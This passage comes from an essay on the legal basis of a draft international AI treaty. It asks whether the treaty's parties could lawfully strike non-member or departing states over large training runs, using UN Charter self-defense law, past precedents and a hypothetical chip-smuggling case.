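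### States that never joined or have left

A treaty does not bind a state that has not accepted it. Its parties also cannot give themselves a right to attack such a state, because their obligations under the UN Charter prevail over any other agreement. Article XII invokes self-defense, but a training run does not become an armed attack because the parties agree to call it a threat to everyone.

Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal met the same objection. A commenter on a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that allowed force against a non-member that had not attacked first. Yudkowsky had cited Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent, but the commenter pointed out that the raid was unlawful and that no treaty had authorized it. The precedents in the November draft, which include the Stuxnet malware, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and the American and British bombing of Iraq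 in 1998, have similar weaknesses. The two governments justified the 1998 bombing by earlier Security Council resolutions, but other Council members disputed that those resolutions still authorized force. These examples show that powerful states sometimes attack weapons programs, but they don't establish a right to do so.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky compares enforcing such a treaty to enforcing ordinary law, in which force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". If North Korea built a secret data center, he would want diplomats to warn it that the site would be destroyed with conventional weapons unless it was shut down. Clear warnings could prevent a war from starting by mistake. But a government can punish people on its territory because it has authority over them, and a coalition has no such authority over a country that never joined the treaty.

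Under Article XV, a state leaving the treaty must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, disable its chip clusters or hand them over. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. The duties during the notice period are enforceable in principle, and a state that ignored them would still be responsible for the breach after it left. But its consent to future attacks would end with its membership. The drafters cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council drew its authority from the UN Charter, though, and did not authorize force.

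Those sanctions suggest a better way to deal with outsiders, which is to require the Security Council's approval for attacks on non-parties unless an armed attack is imminent. This would remove most of the draft's conflict with the Charter. The draft currently treats an appeal to the Council as one of several steps before a party acts alone. If the United States and China led the coalition, neither would be likely to veto a resolution authorizing force against a rogue project, though France, Russia or the United Kingdom still could.

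### The training limit as evidence

A training limit cannot authorize force, but it could help prove necessity. Now, each government decides for itself which projects are dangerous. If dozens of countries had agreed on a limit, the threatened state could show that others shared its fear and that the host state had been warned. A refusal to stop or admit inspectors would then be good evidence that peaceful means had failed. Cohen and Shany used the IAEA board's finding against Iran in a similar way in 2025, although Gill still doubted that force was a last resort.

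Crossing the limit would be much weaker evidence that an attack was coming. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". That is sensible for a safety rule, but it means many projects over the limit would be harmless. The head of the agreement's technical body could also change the limit for 30 days without the council's approval, so a developer might cross it without intending to defy anyone.

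### Case A under the draft

If the 50,000 smuggled chips in Case A were as fast as H100s and ran at half their peak speed, they would pass the training limit in about 11 hours. Six weeks of training would use about 90 times the limit.

Suppose the host state and the threatened state are both parties. The host is already in breach because it has not declared the chips. The threatened state notifies it and has a right to an answer within five days. If the council then acts at once, inspectors could be at the converted factory in about a week, with five weeks of training left. If the host turned them away, it could no longer argue that it had no duty to admit foreigners. The council could order it to give up the chips and call for sanctions. If it still refused, the threatened state would have a strong case that only force would work. If the host's allies were also parties, they would have promised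 not to retaliate against a measured strike, which lowers the risk of a wider war and so the expected harm.

But the threatened state would still need to show an imminent armed attack, and its evidence would still be the intercepted messages. China could also block an inspection if the host were its ally, and the threatened state would then learn nothing new about the factory.

If the host never joined, it breaks no promise by hiding the chips, exceeding the limit or refusing inspectors. The threatened state could offer the same inspection terms, but the deadlines would not bind the host. The threatened state would still benefit from its own membership because, having given up large training runs, it could object to the host's project without running a similar one. Otherwise its legal position would be much the same as if the draft did not exist. Without the messages about its air defenses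 and power grid, it would have no case for self-defense, but Article XII would still appear to permit the strike.
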